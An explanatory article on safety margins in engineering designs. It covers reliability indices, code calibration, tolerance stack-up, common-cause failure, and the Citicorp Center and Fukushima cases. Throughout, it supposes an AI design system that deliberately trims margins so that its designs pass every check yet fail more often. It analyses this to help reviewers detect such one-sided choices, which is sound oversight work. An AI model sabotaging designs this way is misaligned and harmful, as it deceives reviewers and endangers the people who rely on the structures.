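# Deliberate erosion of safety margins in AI-produced engineering designs

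## What is a safety margin, and where in a design does it sit?

An engineering design is safe partly because it is stronger than its expected loads require, and engineers call this extra strength a safety margin. Before a design goes into production, someone reviews it, mostly by reading a list of checks that each compare a calculated load with a permitted strength. Much of the margin sits in the numbers that go into these checks, such as the assumed load, steel strength and amount of rust. A designer can reduce the margin in several of these numbers while keeping each within the rules. The resulting design can pass every check and still be weaker than its reviewers believe, because they usually assume that a design that passes has the customary margin. Cost-cutting or confusion between teams can produce such a design. A human designer or an AI design system that wanted the product to fail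 could also produce one, and the calculations would look much the same.

### One rod, with numbers

Suppose a round steel rod holds up a tank. The tank weighs 40 kilonewtons (kN), about four tonnes, and its contents weigh up to 30 kN. The *demand* on the rod, meaning the load or other effect it must bear, is therefore 70 kN. The rod is 25 mm across, with a cross-section of 491 mm², and its steel starts to stretch permanently at 275 newtons per square millimetre. If we count permanent stretch as failure, the rod's *capacity*, meaning the most it can bear before it fails, is 135 kN.

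Engineers commonly express the surplus as either a safety margin, which is capacity minus demand, or a *factor of safety*, which is capacity divided by demand. Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Margins in design*, a literature review, that people often confuse the two, and that the difference matters when several margins or factors accumulate, because margins add and factors multiply.

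Modern structural codes mostly use *partial factors* instead of one overall factor of safety. A partial factor is a multiplier for one source of uncertainty, such as one type of load. *The Second Generation Eurocodes* (Formichi, 2025) gives the values in the European structural standards as 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the tank, and 1.50 for variable loads, such as its contents. (Formichi chairs the committee for the standard that sets these values.) Codes can also apply a partial factor to the strength of the material, which is set to 1.0 for the rod to keep the arithmetic simple. The *utilisation ratio* is the factored demand divided by the capacity that the code allows, and a design with a ratio of 1.0 just passes.

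| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 40 + 30 | 70 kN |
| Capacity | 491 × 275 | 135 kN |
| Safety margin | 135 − 70 | 65 kN |
| Factor of safety | 135 ÷ 70 | 1.93 |
| Factored demand | 1.35 × 40 + 1.50 × 30 | 99 kN |
| Utilisation ratio | 99 ÷ 135 | 0.73 |

### Where the margin sits

The ratio of 0.73 is only a partial account of the rod's reserve, because each number in the table may or may not already include some.

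The first place for margin is the *assumed loads*, the designer's statement of what the part will have to carry. Thirty kilonewtons might be the weight of a tank when full or at its normal operating level. A designer who writes 36 where 30 would have done has put margin into the load, and the ratio does not show it. Specifications often leave room for this sort of choice. *Consequence-guided clarification* (2026) covers computer-optimised shapes made from incomplete specifications. In 101 of its 134 cases, the design based on the default reading failed under at least one reading that the specification left open. Many of those failures were crude, with most of a load falling where the optimiser had left no material, so the figure does not show how often real designs fall slightly short.

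The *calculation model* is the simplified physics that turns loads into stresses. For the rod, it assumes a pull exactly along the centre line. If the pull is 1 mm off centre, the rod bends a little as well as stretching, and a check on its most stressed edge gives 0.97 instead of 0.73. Codes also leave some modelling choices open. The Eurocodes let a designer apply a single partial factor to all of a structure's own weight, even the parts that relieve the rest, provided the design is not sensitive to how that weight varies from place to place. In two beams that Formichi works through, using separate factors instead raises the design bending moment by about 6% in one and about 68% in the other.

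A *material allowable* is the strength value a designer may assume for a material, set from test data at a stated probability and confidence. The American rule for large aircraft, *Material strength properties and material design values* in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a value that the material will reach with 99% probability, at 95% confidence, where the loss of a single member would make the component lose its integrity. Where other members would safely carry the load, 90% probability is enough. Most pieces of metal are therefore stronger than the value used in the calculation. A designer may also use a higher value after testing a specimen of each individual item, which is a legitimate reason to give up some of that extra strength.

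*Tolerances* are the variations in size that a drawing permits. If they allow the 25 mm rod to be 24.6 mm, its capacity may be 131 kN. The combined variation in parts that fit together is the *tolerance stack-up*. A *degradation allowance* is extra material or life provided for corrosion, fatigue, creep (slow stretching under a steady load) or other ageing. If the rod loses half a millimetre all round to rust, its capacity at the end of its life is 124 kN, so the original design needs to account for that loss.

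*Redundancy* means having more members or load paths than the job needs, such as a second rod that could hold the tank alone. Brahma and colleagues argue that redundancy counts as a margin, though it is a property of the whole arrangement, so checking one rod won't reveal it.

The last source of margin is *rounding up to a stock size*. The tank needs a rod of only 21.4 mm, but if the supplier stocks 20 and 25 mm, the designer orders 25 mm. In this example, rounding up accounts for the entire gap between 0.73 and 1.0, although nobody chose the larger rod for safety.

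### What the code requires and what it leaves to the designer

The *code minimum* is the lowest margin that the governing code or standard accepts. For the rod, it corresponds to a capacity of 99 kN, so 29 of the 65 kN of margin are compulsory. The other 36 kN are *discretionary margin*, which depends on choices the code leaves to the designer. A 21.4 mm rod would have no discretionary margin and would still pass, with a factor of safety of 1.41. Any caution in the assumed loads or the calculation model adds to the discretionary margin where the code leaves these to the designer.

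It would be a mistake to treat the code minimum as a physical threshold, with safety on one side and collapse on the other. Brahma and colleagues trace the factor of 1.5 in American aircraft design to the 1930s and an engineer named Shanley, who derived it from earlier aircraft with good service records and did not regard it as sacred. The Eurocode values have a similar character. Formichi quotes a background report in which a mathematical optimisation produced factors of about 1.20 for permanent loads and 1.75 for variable ones. The report advised caution about such a jump, partly because the track record of existing structures showed no urgent need for it, and called 1.35 and 1.50 an acceptable compromise. (The rod would barely notice: its factored demand would go from 99 to 100.5 kN.)

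Service records come from products that had whatever discretionary margin their designers added. A good record is therefore weaker evidence for a design exactly at the minimum than for one with the usual surplus. According to a note in the new European standard, the standard makes no allowance for gross human errors and leaves them to quality management. If quality management misses such an error, surplus strength may be the only thing that prevents a failure.

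In some trades, engineers have a great deal of discretion over the size of a margin. *Margins Leading to Over-Capacity* (Jones, Eckert and Gericke, 2018) collects the margins that guidance documents quote for heating and ventilation plant: 10% to 25% for boilers, 10% to 30% for fans, and 10% to 200% for the extra capacity to warm a boiler system up from cold. An engineer sizing a boiler can therefore cite a publication for adding either 10% or 25%. The industry report behind most of these figures could not establish where many of them came from.

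### Buffer and excess

Whether it is safe to remove some discretionary margin depends on what it was for. *Design margins* (Eckert, Isaksson and Earl, 2019) splits every margin into *buffer*, which deals with uncertainty, and *excess*, the overcapacity that remains. If nobody has weighed the tank's contents and they might come to 40 kN instead of 30 kN, then 10 kN of the rod's margin is buffer. If the engineers weigh the contents and find 30 kN, those 10 kN become excess, even though the rod hasn't changed. They can then use the 10 kN for a lighter rod or a bigger tank, which would have been reckless before the weighing.

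A design with no safety margin can meet every requirement in the calculations and still have a substantial chance of violating one in practice. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026) describes how a pair of telecommunication satellites was optimised. The best design satisfied all its constraints, some only barely. Once the analysis included uncertainty, the probability of violating those tight constraints was near 50%. A violation here means something like needing more propellant than the limit allows, not the satellites falling apart. A probability of about 50% is expected when the best estimate lies exactly on the limit and errors are equally likely in either direction.

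In practice, the line between buffer and excess is open to interpretation because firms seldom put numbers on their uncertainties, as Eckert, Isaksson and their co-authors later acknowledged. Anyone who removes buffer can therefore describe it as excess, and a reviewer will find it difficult to prove them wrong unless someone wrote down what the buffer was for.

### What happens to margins inside a company

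The best evidence on whether people write margins down comes from *Design margins in industrial practice* (Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues, 2020), a study centred on the truck maker Volvo. In October 2013, the researchers began interviewing experienced engineers who helped design Volvo's truck chassis. They asked how each engineer handled change, variation and the risk of failure, then picked out the passages about margins from the interview transcripts. A second round in December 2014 concentrated on the cooling system. In 2016, they held three more interviews at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components, to see whether the findings applied there too. They also took their findings back to the Volvo engineers, who recognised all the kinds of margin the researchers had identified.

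People at Volvo added margin at almost every stage, under different names, and did not disclose how much they had added or why. Product planners left "room for growth" for later generations of truck. Requirements engineers added safety factors because customers overload trucks and use them in other ways the company cannot foresee. The designers received the result as a target, without the reasoning behind it, then added their own margin in case the requirements went up. One engineer said that "you are more or less stupid if you don't perform overdesign initially". Shared parts added more surplus. In one case, the airflow required a 63 cm cooling fan, and the next suitable size was 68 cm.

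Some of the failure to declare margins was rational. A designer with an undeclared reserve can meet the next demand without a redesign, and a supplier with one may be able to sell the same part again for the next model. Much of it was ordinary working practice. Designers had a fair sense of the margins on their own components but rarely recorded them, so when teams changed, the reasons for the dimensions were lost. Late in development, a separate group of engineers searched the design for overdesign they could remove to save money.

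Testing rarely showed how large the margins were. The company tested its trucks to see whether they met the requirements, but seldom to destruction, because prototypes are expensive. One engineer said, "We pass the test but we don't know by how much we passed it". Another complained that a part with a 1% margin and a part with a 150% margin give the same result. Simulation could have shown the margin, because the company's analysts ran their models until the part broke. According to *Design Margins* (Eckert, 2015), a set of slides on the early interviews, the engineers could have worked out margins within a few hours of a request and tracked them through a project, but they did neither.

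Jones and colleagues found much the same in a British hospital whose boiler house had more than four times the capacity the site needed at its peak. To learn why, they reviewed 567 project documents, only one of which gave any evidence of the margins people had applied. More than 60 parties had worked on the upgrade over a decade. Under published guidance, building engineers were supposed to identify and justify each margin and get a senior engineer's approval, but Jones and colleagues judge that the industry largely ignores this guidance.

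These are small, qualitative studies by overlapping groups of researchers, and they mostly found too much margin. They aren't evidence that trucks or hospitals are unsafe. But the ignorance they found is relevant here, because an organisation that can't say why its boilers are four times too big would probably also have trouble explaining why a bracket has a 10% reserve, or noticing that it used to have 20%.

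### How a hidden margin disappears

Suppose the rod's first designer had assumed 36 kN for the tank's contents, because sludge builds up at the bottom, but had not recorded the reason. The factored demand is then 108 kN and the utilisation ratio 0.80. Two years later a colleague notices that the data sheet gives 30 kN and corrects what looks like an error. The ratio falls to 0.73, so the rod now seems stronger than it needs to be, and someone replaces it with a 24 mm rod to save money, which brings the ratio back to 0.80.

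A reviewer comparing the two versions sees the same ratio in both and a load that now matches its source. But the new rod is 8% weaker, and the sludge is still there. Each step was defensible given what the person taking it knew, and no check failed. To catch the loss, the reviewer would have had to know that the extra 6 kN was a buffer, and the only person who knew that had not written it down.

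Brahma and colleagues report that some researchers use "margin erosion" for the way a component gradually absorbs successive changes until it can absorb no more and the next change spreads to its neighbours. Eckert's slides show three versions of a design, each with less margin than the last, until a final change exceeds what remains. The blame, and sometimes the cost, may then fall on whoever asked for that final change, although earlier changes had used up most of the margin.

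A wider meaning is more useful to a reviewer. *Margin erosion* is the loss of margin through successive choices, whatever the motive. *Deliberate erosion* is margin erosion that a designer, human or machine, chooses in order to make failure more likely. We can't tell from the story of the rod whether the erosion was deliberate. The colleague who corrected the load may have been tidying up, or may have known about the sludge. The reviewer needs to find out whether the design has lost margin it needed, and then whether anything in the calculations or the record could distinguish an honest saving from sabotage.

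## How much safety can a design lose while every check still passes?

A code check returns only pass or fail, so a part that barely passes gets the same result as one that passes easily. A checker can see that a utilisation ratio of 0.73 leaves more room than 0.99, but can't tell from the ratio how much more likely failure has become. In the example below, a part becomes about 19 times more likely to fail and still passes the same check.

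### The reliability index

Strengths and loads vary, but a check uses a single value for each. To estimate the chance of failure, we have to use their full distributions.

Call the capacity R and the demand S. Each has a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the values scatter around the mean. The part fails if R minus S is below zero. If R and S vary independently, their difference has a mean of μR − μS and a standard deviation of √(σR² + σS²). The *reliability index*, β, is the first of these divided by the second:

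β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

β is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If R and S are both normally distributed, β alone determines the probability of failure.

Suppose a beam has a mean capacity of 200, in any consistent units, with a standard deviation of 20. The largest demand on it over its lifetime averages 100, also with a standard deviation of 20. Capacity minus demand then averages 100 with a standard deviation of 28.3, so the reliability index β is 3.54 and the probability of failure is about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If a few small choices cut the mean capacity by 15%, to 170, and its standard deviation to 17, β falls to 2.67 and failure becomes 19 times more likely, with a probability of about 0.0038, or one in 260.

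The example assumes both versions pass the same check. Such a check might require the strength that 95% of such beams exceed to be at least 1.4 times the mean demand, or 140. That strength is 167 for the original beam and 142 for the weaker one.

| Version | Mean capacity (standard deviation) | Mean capacity ÷ mean demand | Utilisation ratio | β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
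| Original | 200 (20) | 2.0 | 0.84 | 3.54 | 0.0002 |
| Weaker | 170 (17) | 1.7 | 0.99 | 2.67 | 0.0038 |
| More variable | 200 (30) | 2.0 | 0.93 | 2.77 | 0.0028 |

In the last row, the beams' average strength is unchanged, and the factor of safety calculated from the means is still 2.0. But strength varies more from beam to beam, which alone makes failure about 14 times more likely. Code writers allow for this variation when they set partial factors. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) explains that a more variable material typically needs a larger factor to keep the same reliability. The factor provides the intended reliability only if the material on site is as consistent as the code writers assumed.

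The figure of 19 depends on the normal distribution, which fits extreme loads poorly. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) describes extreme wind and snow with a Gumbel distribution, which makes very high values more likely. If the beam's demand followed that distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the original would fail with a probability of about 0.002 and the weaker version with a probability of about 0.011. Failure would then be more likely in both versions, and the cut would multiply the risk by about five. β is therefore better for comparing two versions of a design than for predicting how many will collapse.

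### A-basis and B-basis strengths

The designer also chooses which strength value to use in a check. In aircraft work, an *A-basis* value is a strength that at least 99% of the material will exceed, with 95% confidence. For a *B-basis* value, the percentage is 90%, with the same confidence. Engineers need the confidence level because they test only a sample. If they repeated the test programme many times, about 95% of the resulting values would be low enough for at least the stated percentage of the material to exceed them.

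The American rule for large aircraft, as given in eCFR, sets the same two levels without using these names. It uses the 99% value for a single critical member and the 90% value where other members would safely take over the load. eCFR's *Material strength properties and design values*, the equivalent rule for smaller helicopters, makes the same distinction. The large-aircraft rule also lets the regulator approve other values and requires designers to consider temperature and moisture where these significantly affect an essential part.

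Suppose a metal has a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and engineers have tested enough of it that sampling error is negligible. The A-basis value is then 88.4 and the B-basis value is 93.6, about 6% higher. If they had tested only ten specimens and found the same mean and standard deviation, the values would drop to about 80 and 88, and the gap would widen to 10%.

A member sized to the B-basis value can therefore be about 6% smaller than one sized to the A-basis value, with the same utilisation ratio. Reducing the capacity of the original beam in the worked example by that much would roughly triple its probability of failure. This is acceptable in a redundant structure, because the neighbouring members can carry the load if one fails, so the checker has to establish whether the structure is redundant.

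### Tolerance stack-up

Designers face a similar choice when parts fit together. Suppose five parts sit end to end, each with a permitted length error of ±0.1 mm, and there is 0.3 mm of clearance to keep the stack from jamming. If the designer checks the worst case, in which every part is 0.1 mm too long, the stack is 0.5 mm too long and the design fails.

The statistical method relies on the fact that five independent errors will rarely all be large and in the same direction. It combines the tolerances as the *root sum of squares*, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Here that is √(5 × 0.1²), or ±0.22 mm, so the same design passes easily. If ±0.1 mm covers three standard deviations for each part, ±0.22 mm covers three for the stack, and only about three assemblies in a thousand will fall outside it.

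The smaller figure holds only if the parts' errors are independent, so that one long part does not make the next more likely to be long, and each part's errors are centred on the intended length. Parts from one machine can violate both conditions. Suppose a worn tool makes every part about 0.05 mm too long, with a scatter of ±0.05 mm around that. Almost every part still passes inspection, but the average stack is 0.25 mm too long. About three stacks in four exceed the calculated ±0.22 mm, and roughly one in eleven uses up the whole clearance.

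The statistical method is standard practice, and worst-case design can be needlessly expensive. But the worst-case figure holds whenever the parts are within tolerance. The statistical figure also requires a centred process and independent errors, so a checker who finds the statistical ±0.22 mm in a calculation can reasonably ask for measurements showing both.

### The reply that the minimum is already safe

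Many engineers would say that these losses matter less than they seem to, because the code minimum is itself meant to be safe. Code writers choose the partial factors so that a design that just passes is acceptably reliable, a process called *code calibration*. They size a range of typical members so that each just passes, calculate β for each one, and adjust the factors until the β values are as close as possible to a *target reliability*.

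According to *Hidden safety in structural design codes* (Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub, 2022), code writers typically set the target reliability at the average of existing practice, assuming that society accepts the current level. A new edition of a code therefore shouldn't change the general level of safety much.

Current standards state their targets for the reliability index β over different periods, which makes them easy to misread. Formichi gives 3.8 over 50 years as the central value in the Eurocodes, though each country may set its own. *Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, gives one-year values from 3.1 to 4.7, depending on the consequences of failure and the cost of making the structure safer, with 4.2 for the most common case. Köhler's course slides, *Target Reliability II* (2025), attribute the same table of values to the international standard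 ISO 2394. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* gives two figures from the American loading standard, ASCE 7-22, for ordinary buildings that would bend before they break: a β of 3.0 and an annual failure probability of 3 in 100,000. These agree only if the β covers about 50 years.

| Standard | Case | Target β | Period | Approximate probability of failure over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
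| Eurocode (EN 1990) | Central value | 3.8 | 50 years | 0.00007 |
| JCSS and ISO 2394 | Most common case | 4.2 | 1 year | 0.0005 |
| ASCE 7-22 | Ordinary building, ductile failure | 3.0 | About 50 years | 0.0015 |

For standards that give a yearly probability, the last column shows that probability multiplied by 50. The standards are also based on different assumptions about loads and strengths, so the table doesn't show that European buildings are 20 times safer than American ones.

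If the beam in the worked example has a 50-year life, the original version's reliability index of 3.54 is slightly below the Eurocode target and above the other two. The weaker version's index of 2.67 is below all three. The reply would be a good one if codes always met their targets, because they would then reject the weaker beam.

### How close designs at the minimum come to the target

Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen tested this for the new Eurocodes with 810 design cases covering steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations, under permanent loads combined with wind, snow or the weight of people and goods. They sized each design exactly at the minimum and calculated its β over 50 years. The Eurocodes let each country choose one of three methods for combining loads. Depending on the method, the average β, weighted by how common each type of member is, was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48,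 against the target of 3.8.

The averages are fairly close, but individual designs vary widely. Under the combination rule with the highest average, β ran from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities of about 0.008 and 0.000003. One design that only just passes can therefore be over 2,000 times more likely to fail than another. Both versions of the beam in the worked example fall inside this range, so real code checks can pass a design as unreliable as the weaker beam even when the designer has made no mistake.

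An average β also makes a group of designs look safer than it is. Two designs with β values of 3.1 and 4.5 average 3.8, but their average probability of failure is nearly seven times that of a design at 3.8. Almost all of that probability comes from the weaker design. Formichi quotes a background report claiming only that Eurocode designs meet the target "on average" and with sufficient accuracy.

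Much of the scatter comes from keeping the code simple. The Eurocodes apply the same factor of 1.50 to wind, snow and the loads from a building's use, although some are much harder to predict than others. When Köhler and colleagues gave each load its own factor, the best-fitting values were 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for use, and the standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

American engineers met a similar problem with snow. According to STRUCTURE magazine, their old factor of 1.6 came from the average behaviour of snow at eight locations. In places such as Baltimore, which usually gets little snow but occasionally a great deal, it gave too little protection. ASCE 7-22 raised Baltimore's factored ground snow load from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot. Before that, a designer who followed the national standard there could have produced a roof well below the intended reliability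 without making a single questionable choice. (Baltimore County had noticed and required more.)

The scatter also depends on which permitted values a country adopts. In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated β for beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls under the national choices of 20 European countries. The results ranged from 2.9 for a composite steel and concrete slab to 6.8 for a masonry wall. Most common cases met the target. But under some of the load combination rules, choosing the lowest recommended value for one input, the load from use, was often enough to make composite, steel and timber members miss it. The researchers advised narrowing the recommended range.

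Researchers disagree on whether average reliability is slightly too low or slightly too high. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) found that the averages generally exceed the target. Like the other studies, it also found a large scatter and a "non-negligible" share of design situations below the target. For a checker with one design to judge, these findings matter more than the average.

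There are good reasons not to be alarmed by this. Köhler and colleagues warn that their values depend on their assumptions, and they report that about 20 years of Eurocode use have produced no evidence of higher failure rates. Markova and colleagues note that a whole structure is normally more reliable than a single member.

### What calibration takes for granted

The good safety record of existing buildings is weak evidence for a design that only just passes, because most of those buildings were well above the minimum. Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, collected the designs of 23 steel-framed buildings from leading British firms and calculated utilisation ratios for 10,130 beams. The ratio averaged 0.40 across the buildings, or 0.54 if heavier beams count for more. On average, twice as many beams were below 0.20 as above 0.80. The ratios were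 low mainly because of labour costs, since a building with a few repeated beam sizes is cheaper to make and put up than one with a different size in every position.

Moynihan and Allwood regard this extra steel as waste that does nothing for safety. That is reasonable if the calculations are right, but the extra steel also protects against errors in them. In the worked example, doubling the weaker beam's capacity lowers its ratio to about 0.5 and raises β from 2.67 to about 6. One of the 23 buildings averaged 0.90, so designs close to the limit exist but are unusual.

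Calibration also assumes the usual calculation methods. Teichgräber and colleagues use "hidden safety" for the surplus that arises when a simple model overestimates loads or underestimates strength. For example, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen assume that a steel beam's real bending capacity averages 15% more than the standard formula predicts, and that the yield strength used in the check is 83% of the true average. Together, these assumptions make the average beam about 39% stronger than calculated. The partial factor on the steel is 1.0, so the surplus in strength comes entirely from these two assumptions.

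If a designer replaces the standard formula with a more accurate one that removes the 15% margin, the beam can lose 13% of its capacity and keep the same utilisation ratio. Teichgräber and colleagues point out that this doesn't always reduce safety, because a better model also has less uncertainty, which raises reliability. Either effect can be larger, and they propose adjusting the partial factors to compensate. Their analysis concerns engineers who adopt a model because it is more accurate. A designer who used it only where it allowed a smaller member, and kept the standard formula everywhere else, would make some members smaller without making any larger. A checker can look for this by asking whether the designer applied the new method throughout.

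The same bias could affect any choice that the code leaves open, and calibration does not guard against it. In his slides, Köhler describes setting a target as a game between the code writer and Chance. The code writer picks a target, Chance picks which structure someone will need, the designer calculates dimensions that meet the target, and Chance decides how strong the materials and how heavy the loads turn out to be. An average over many structures is a sensible aim in this game, because the designer has no preferences and Chance does not favour the weak end of the range. A designer that wanted structures to fail would have a reason to favour the weak end. Its designs could cluster near the bottom of what the code allows, and the average of 3.74 would then be a poor guide to their safety.

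The standards explicitly rely on good faith and competence. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), the British edition of the current European standard, assumes that the designers are qualified and experienced, that they exercise reasonable skill and care, and that someone provides adequate control and supervision. JCSS makes its targets conditional on quality assurance and excludes failures due to human error or ignorance. Bulleit's *Uncertainty in Structural Engineering* (2008) also leaves human error to peer review and inspection.

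None of these documents separately addresses a competent designer who wants the structure to fail. The target reliability assumes reasonable care, so it doesn't apply to such a designer's work, even if every check passes. If a reviewer doubts the designer, replying that the minimum is already safe can't settle those doubts, because the figures behind that reply assume someone has already resolved them.

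## What happens when one event calls on several reduced margins?

A code check covers one part under one set of loads, but a storm or flood acts on many parts at once, so people's safety may depend on several margins together. If a designer has trimmed each margin a little, the losses all go the same way and combine much faster than honest errors, which go both ways and partly cancel.

### How small choices add up

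Suppose five of the numbers behind the steel rod in the first section (load, steel strength, diameter, rust allowance and calculation model) are each 4% off in the direction that makes the rod look stronger. The true ratio of demand to capacity is then 1.04⁵, or about 1.22, times the calculated one. The 21.4 mm rod, which just passes with a calculated factor of safety of 1.41, actually has one of about 1.16.

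Now suppose that each of the five numbers is equally likely to be 4% too high or 4% too low, independently of the others. Some of the errors cancel, so their typical total is the root sum of squares, as with the tolerances in the last section. This is √(5 × 4²), or about 9%. The total is as likely to make the rod stronger as weaker, and all five errors weaken it only once in 32 times.

The gap widens as the number of choices grows, because random errors add up roughly with the square root of their number.

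| Choices, each 4% off | All unfavourable | Typical total if random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 9% |
| 10 | 48% | 13% |
| 20 | 119% | 18% |

Reviewers can test for one-sided choices like these, which may come from cost-cutting or from bad intent.

### Two barriers

Engineers usually protect against a weak part with redundancy. Suppose an event causes a harmful accident only if two independent barriers both fail. If each fails with probability 0.1 when the event happens, both fail with probability 0.01. If erosion raises each probability to 0.5, both fail with probability 0.25, so a fivefold increase for each barrier makes an accident 25 times as likely. For an event that happens once a century, the chance of an accident rises from one in 10,000 a year to one in 400.

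A little erosion is enough to do this. Suppose the load on a barrier during the event averages 100, the barrier's capacity averages 113, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 10. The reliability index β is then 1.3, and the barrier fails about one time in ten. Three unfavourable choices of 4% each lower the average capacity to about 100. A reviewer who sees only that barrier sees an 11% loss of capacity, but the barrier now fails about half the time.

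The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently *within the event*, which is a stricter condition than independence in daily use. Two pumps may break down on unrelated days for 20 years and still stop together when the room floods. If both barriers always fail in the same events, the second adds no protection, and the pair's probability of failure is 0.1 before the erosion and 0.5 after.

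### Common-cause failure

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of two or more parts through one shared cause. It requires both the cause and something that exposes all the parts to it, such as a shared location, power supply, maintenance crew or design. Even if only a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both, the original pair fails with probability 0.018 instead of 0.01.

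The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows for this when it assesses a deficient component in a power plant. Its analysts raise both the probability that the component will fail and the probability that its redundant counterparts will fail from the same cause. In the NRC's experience, the higher potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk.

The same reasoning applies when one engineer or AI system sized both barriers. A reviewer who finds an unexplained reduction in the first barrier's margin should look harder at the second. A third barrier from the same designer would offer less reassurance than one would expect from its calculation alone.

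### Citicorp Center

The best-known case in which one storm could call on several reduced margins is Citicorp Center, a 59-storey Manhattan tower completed in 1977, where the margins were reduced without any intent to weaken the building. The tower stands on four tall columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners, because a church occupied one corner of the site. Diagonal steel braces carry the wind forces down to the columns. Morgenstern (1995) described in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* how the tower's structural engineer, William LeMessurier, came to believe in the summer of 1978 that a storm could bring it down.

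LeMessurier had checked the braces only for wind blowing straight at a face, as the city's building code required. After a student asked about the columns, he worked out the effect of a diagonal wind and found that it raised the force in half the braces by 40%. The braces could take that, but their joints were weaker than he had specified. He had called for welds, which make a joint as strong as the steel it connects. The steel contractor had proposed bolts, which were cheaper and usually adequate, and LeMessurier's New York office had agreed without telling him. *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (Vardaro, 2016) puts the saving at $250,000.

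The bolts had to resist only the difference between the wind pulling a joint apart and the building's weight pressing it together. Suppose the wind pulls with 100 units of force and the weight presses with 75, so that the bolts carry 25. A diagonal wind pulls with 140, but the weight stays the same, so the bolts now carry 65. A 40% increase in the brace has become a 160% increase in the bolts, which is the figure Morgenstern reports. (The 75 is worked back from these two percentages and is only illustrative.)

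LeMessurier then found a second mistake. The steel specification allowed designers to subtract only three-quarters of the weight, which left a reserve in case the wind was stronger than expected. His team had classed the braces as trusses instead of columns and subtracted the full weight. In the example, they designed the bolts for 25 units when the rule called for 44, and Vardaro reports that the joints had half the bolts they should have had. Correcting both the wind direction and the subtraction would give a design force of 84 units, more than three times the 25 the team used.

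LeMessurier calculated that a storm strong enough to break the tower's weakest joint, and so bring down the building, would occur about once every 16 years. The tower also had a *tuned mass damper*, a concrete block of about 400 tons, floating on oil, whose inertia reduces the building's sway. With the damper running, a storm strong enough to cause collapse would occur once every 55 years. But the damper needed mains power, which a major storm could cut. If the power failed in half of the storms in which the damper would have saved the building, the chance of collapse would be about one in 25 each year.

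The damper had worked perfectly since it started up, but that was little evidence of how it would perform in a hurricane. Leslie Robertson, an engineer the insurers' lawyers brought in, refused to count it as a safety device. LeMessurier's team arranged emergency generators, and welders fixed steel plates over more than 200 joints.

### Were the diagonal winds really worse?

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have since questioned the part of this story about the wind. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) used wind-tunnel measurements from a model of similar proportions to calculate the moment-by-moment forces in a tower much like Citicorp Center. Hundreds of sensors on the model recorded pressure 1,000 times a second. In these calculations, diagonal winds loaded the braces 20% to 30% less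 than head-on winds. However, the researchers had neither the original wind-tunnel data nor a complete set of blueprints, and the model stood in open terrain, without the neighbouring skyscrapers.

A follow-up, Duthinh's *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, used results from the tower's 1975 wind-tunnel tests, which did include nearby buildings. Duthinh argues that LeMessurier appears to have treated a diagonal wind as two head-on winds on adjacent faces and added their effects as if both always peaked together. The peaks rarely coincide, so the mistake resembles adding five random errors as though they were all biased the same way.

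Duthinh also notes that a current American standard applies only 75% of each wind load when two act together. That rule alone wouldn't have removed the concern, because in a brace where the effects add, two loads at 75% still total one and a half times a single load. The moment-by-moment calculation is stronger evidence.

NIST's *Blown Away*, a blog post by Duthinh, concludes that if the tower had been safe in head-on winds, it would have been safe in diagonal ones, whether bolted or welded. But subtracting too much of the building's weight would have left the bolts short of their required reserve in head-on winds too, and the NIST work doesn't test the bolts as built. Duthinh calls the diagonal winds the major reason for the repairs, but not the only one.

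The re-analysis also leaves a conflict unresolved. Alan Davenport, who ran the original tests, told LeMessurier in 1978 that the real increase could exceed 40%, and Duthinh is surprised that consulting Davenport did not correct the calculation. The once-in-16-years figure now looks too pessimistic, but the account of the missing bolts still holds.

### Fukushima Daiichi

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, several safety systems depended on the same assumption about tsunami height. The *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) by TEPCO, the plant's operator, gives the assumed height as 3.1 metres in 1966, 5.7 in 2002 and 6.1 in 2009. The tsunami of March 2011 reached 13.1 metres and led to meltdowns in three reactors. It disabled the electrical equipment of five of the plant's six reactors and the seawater pumps that cooled the plant, and it left some control rooms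 without working instruments. Gil, in *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, adds that the tsunami also flooded diesel generators and some of the batteries that backed them up.

The plant had redundant cooling equipment, but TEPCO had designed it for an accident with a single failure. If TEPCO had assumed a higher flood, the requirements for all of these systems would have changed. A better pump or a spare generator in the same basement would have made very little difference. One generator at Unit 6, in a different building, kept running. It also supplied Unit 5, and operators brought both reactors to cold shutdown.

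A thin margin is especially dangerous in a flood. *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011), the report of a fact-finding team from the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes that equipment usually works until the rising water reaches it and then stops, rather than failing gradually.

### Reviewing by event

Reviewers usually divide a design among themselves, with one person checking the frame, another the connections, and a third the machinery. At Citicorp Center, each design choice had a justification that would have satisfied someone looking only at that choice.

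| Choice | Justification at the time | Consequence in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Check head-on winds only | The city code required no more | Nobody had checked the bolts for diagonal winds |
| Use bolts instead of welds | Bolts were cheaper and usually adequate | The joints were weaker than the braces |
| Subtract all the weight | The team classed the braces as trusses | The bolts had too little reserve |
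| Run the damper on mains power | The damper was there for comfort | The damper could stop when the building needed it |

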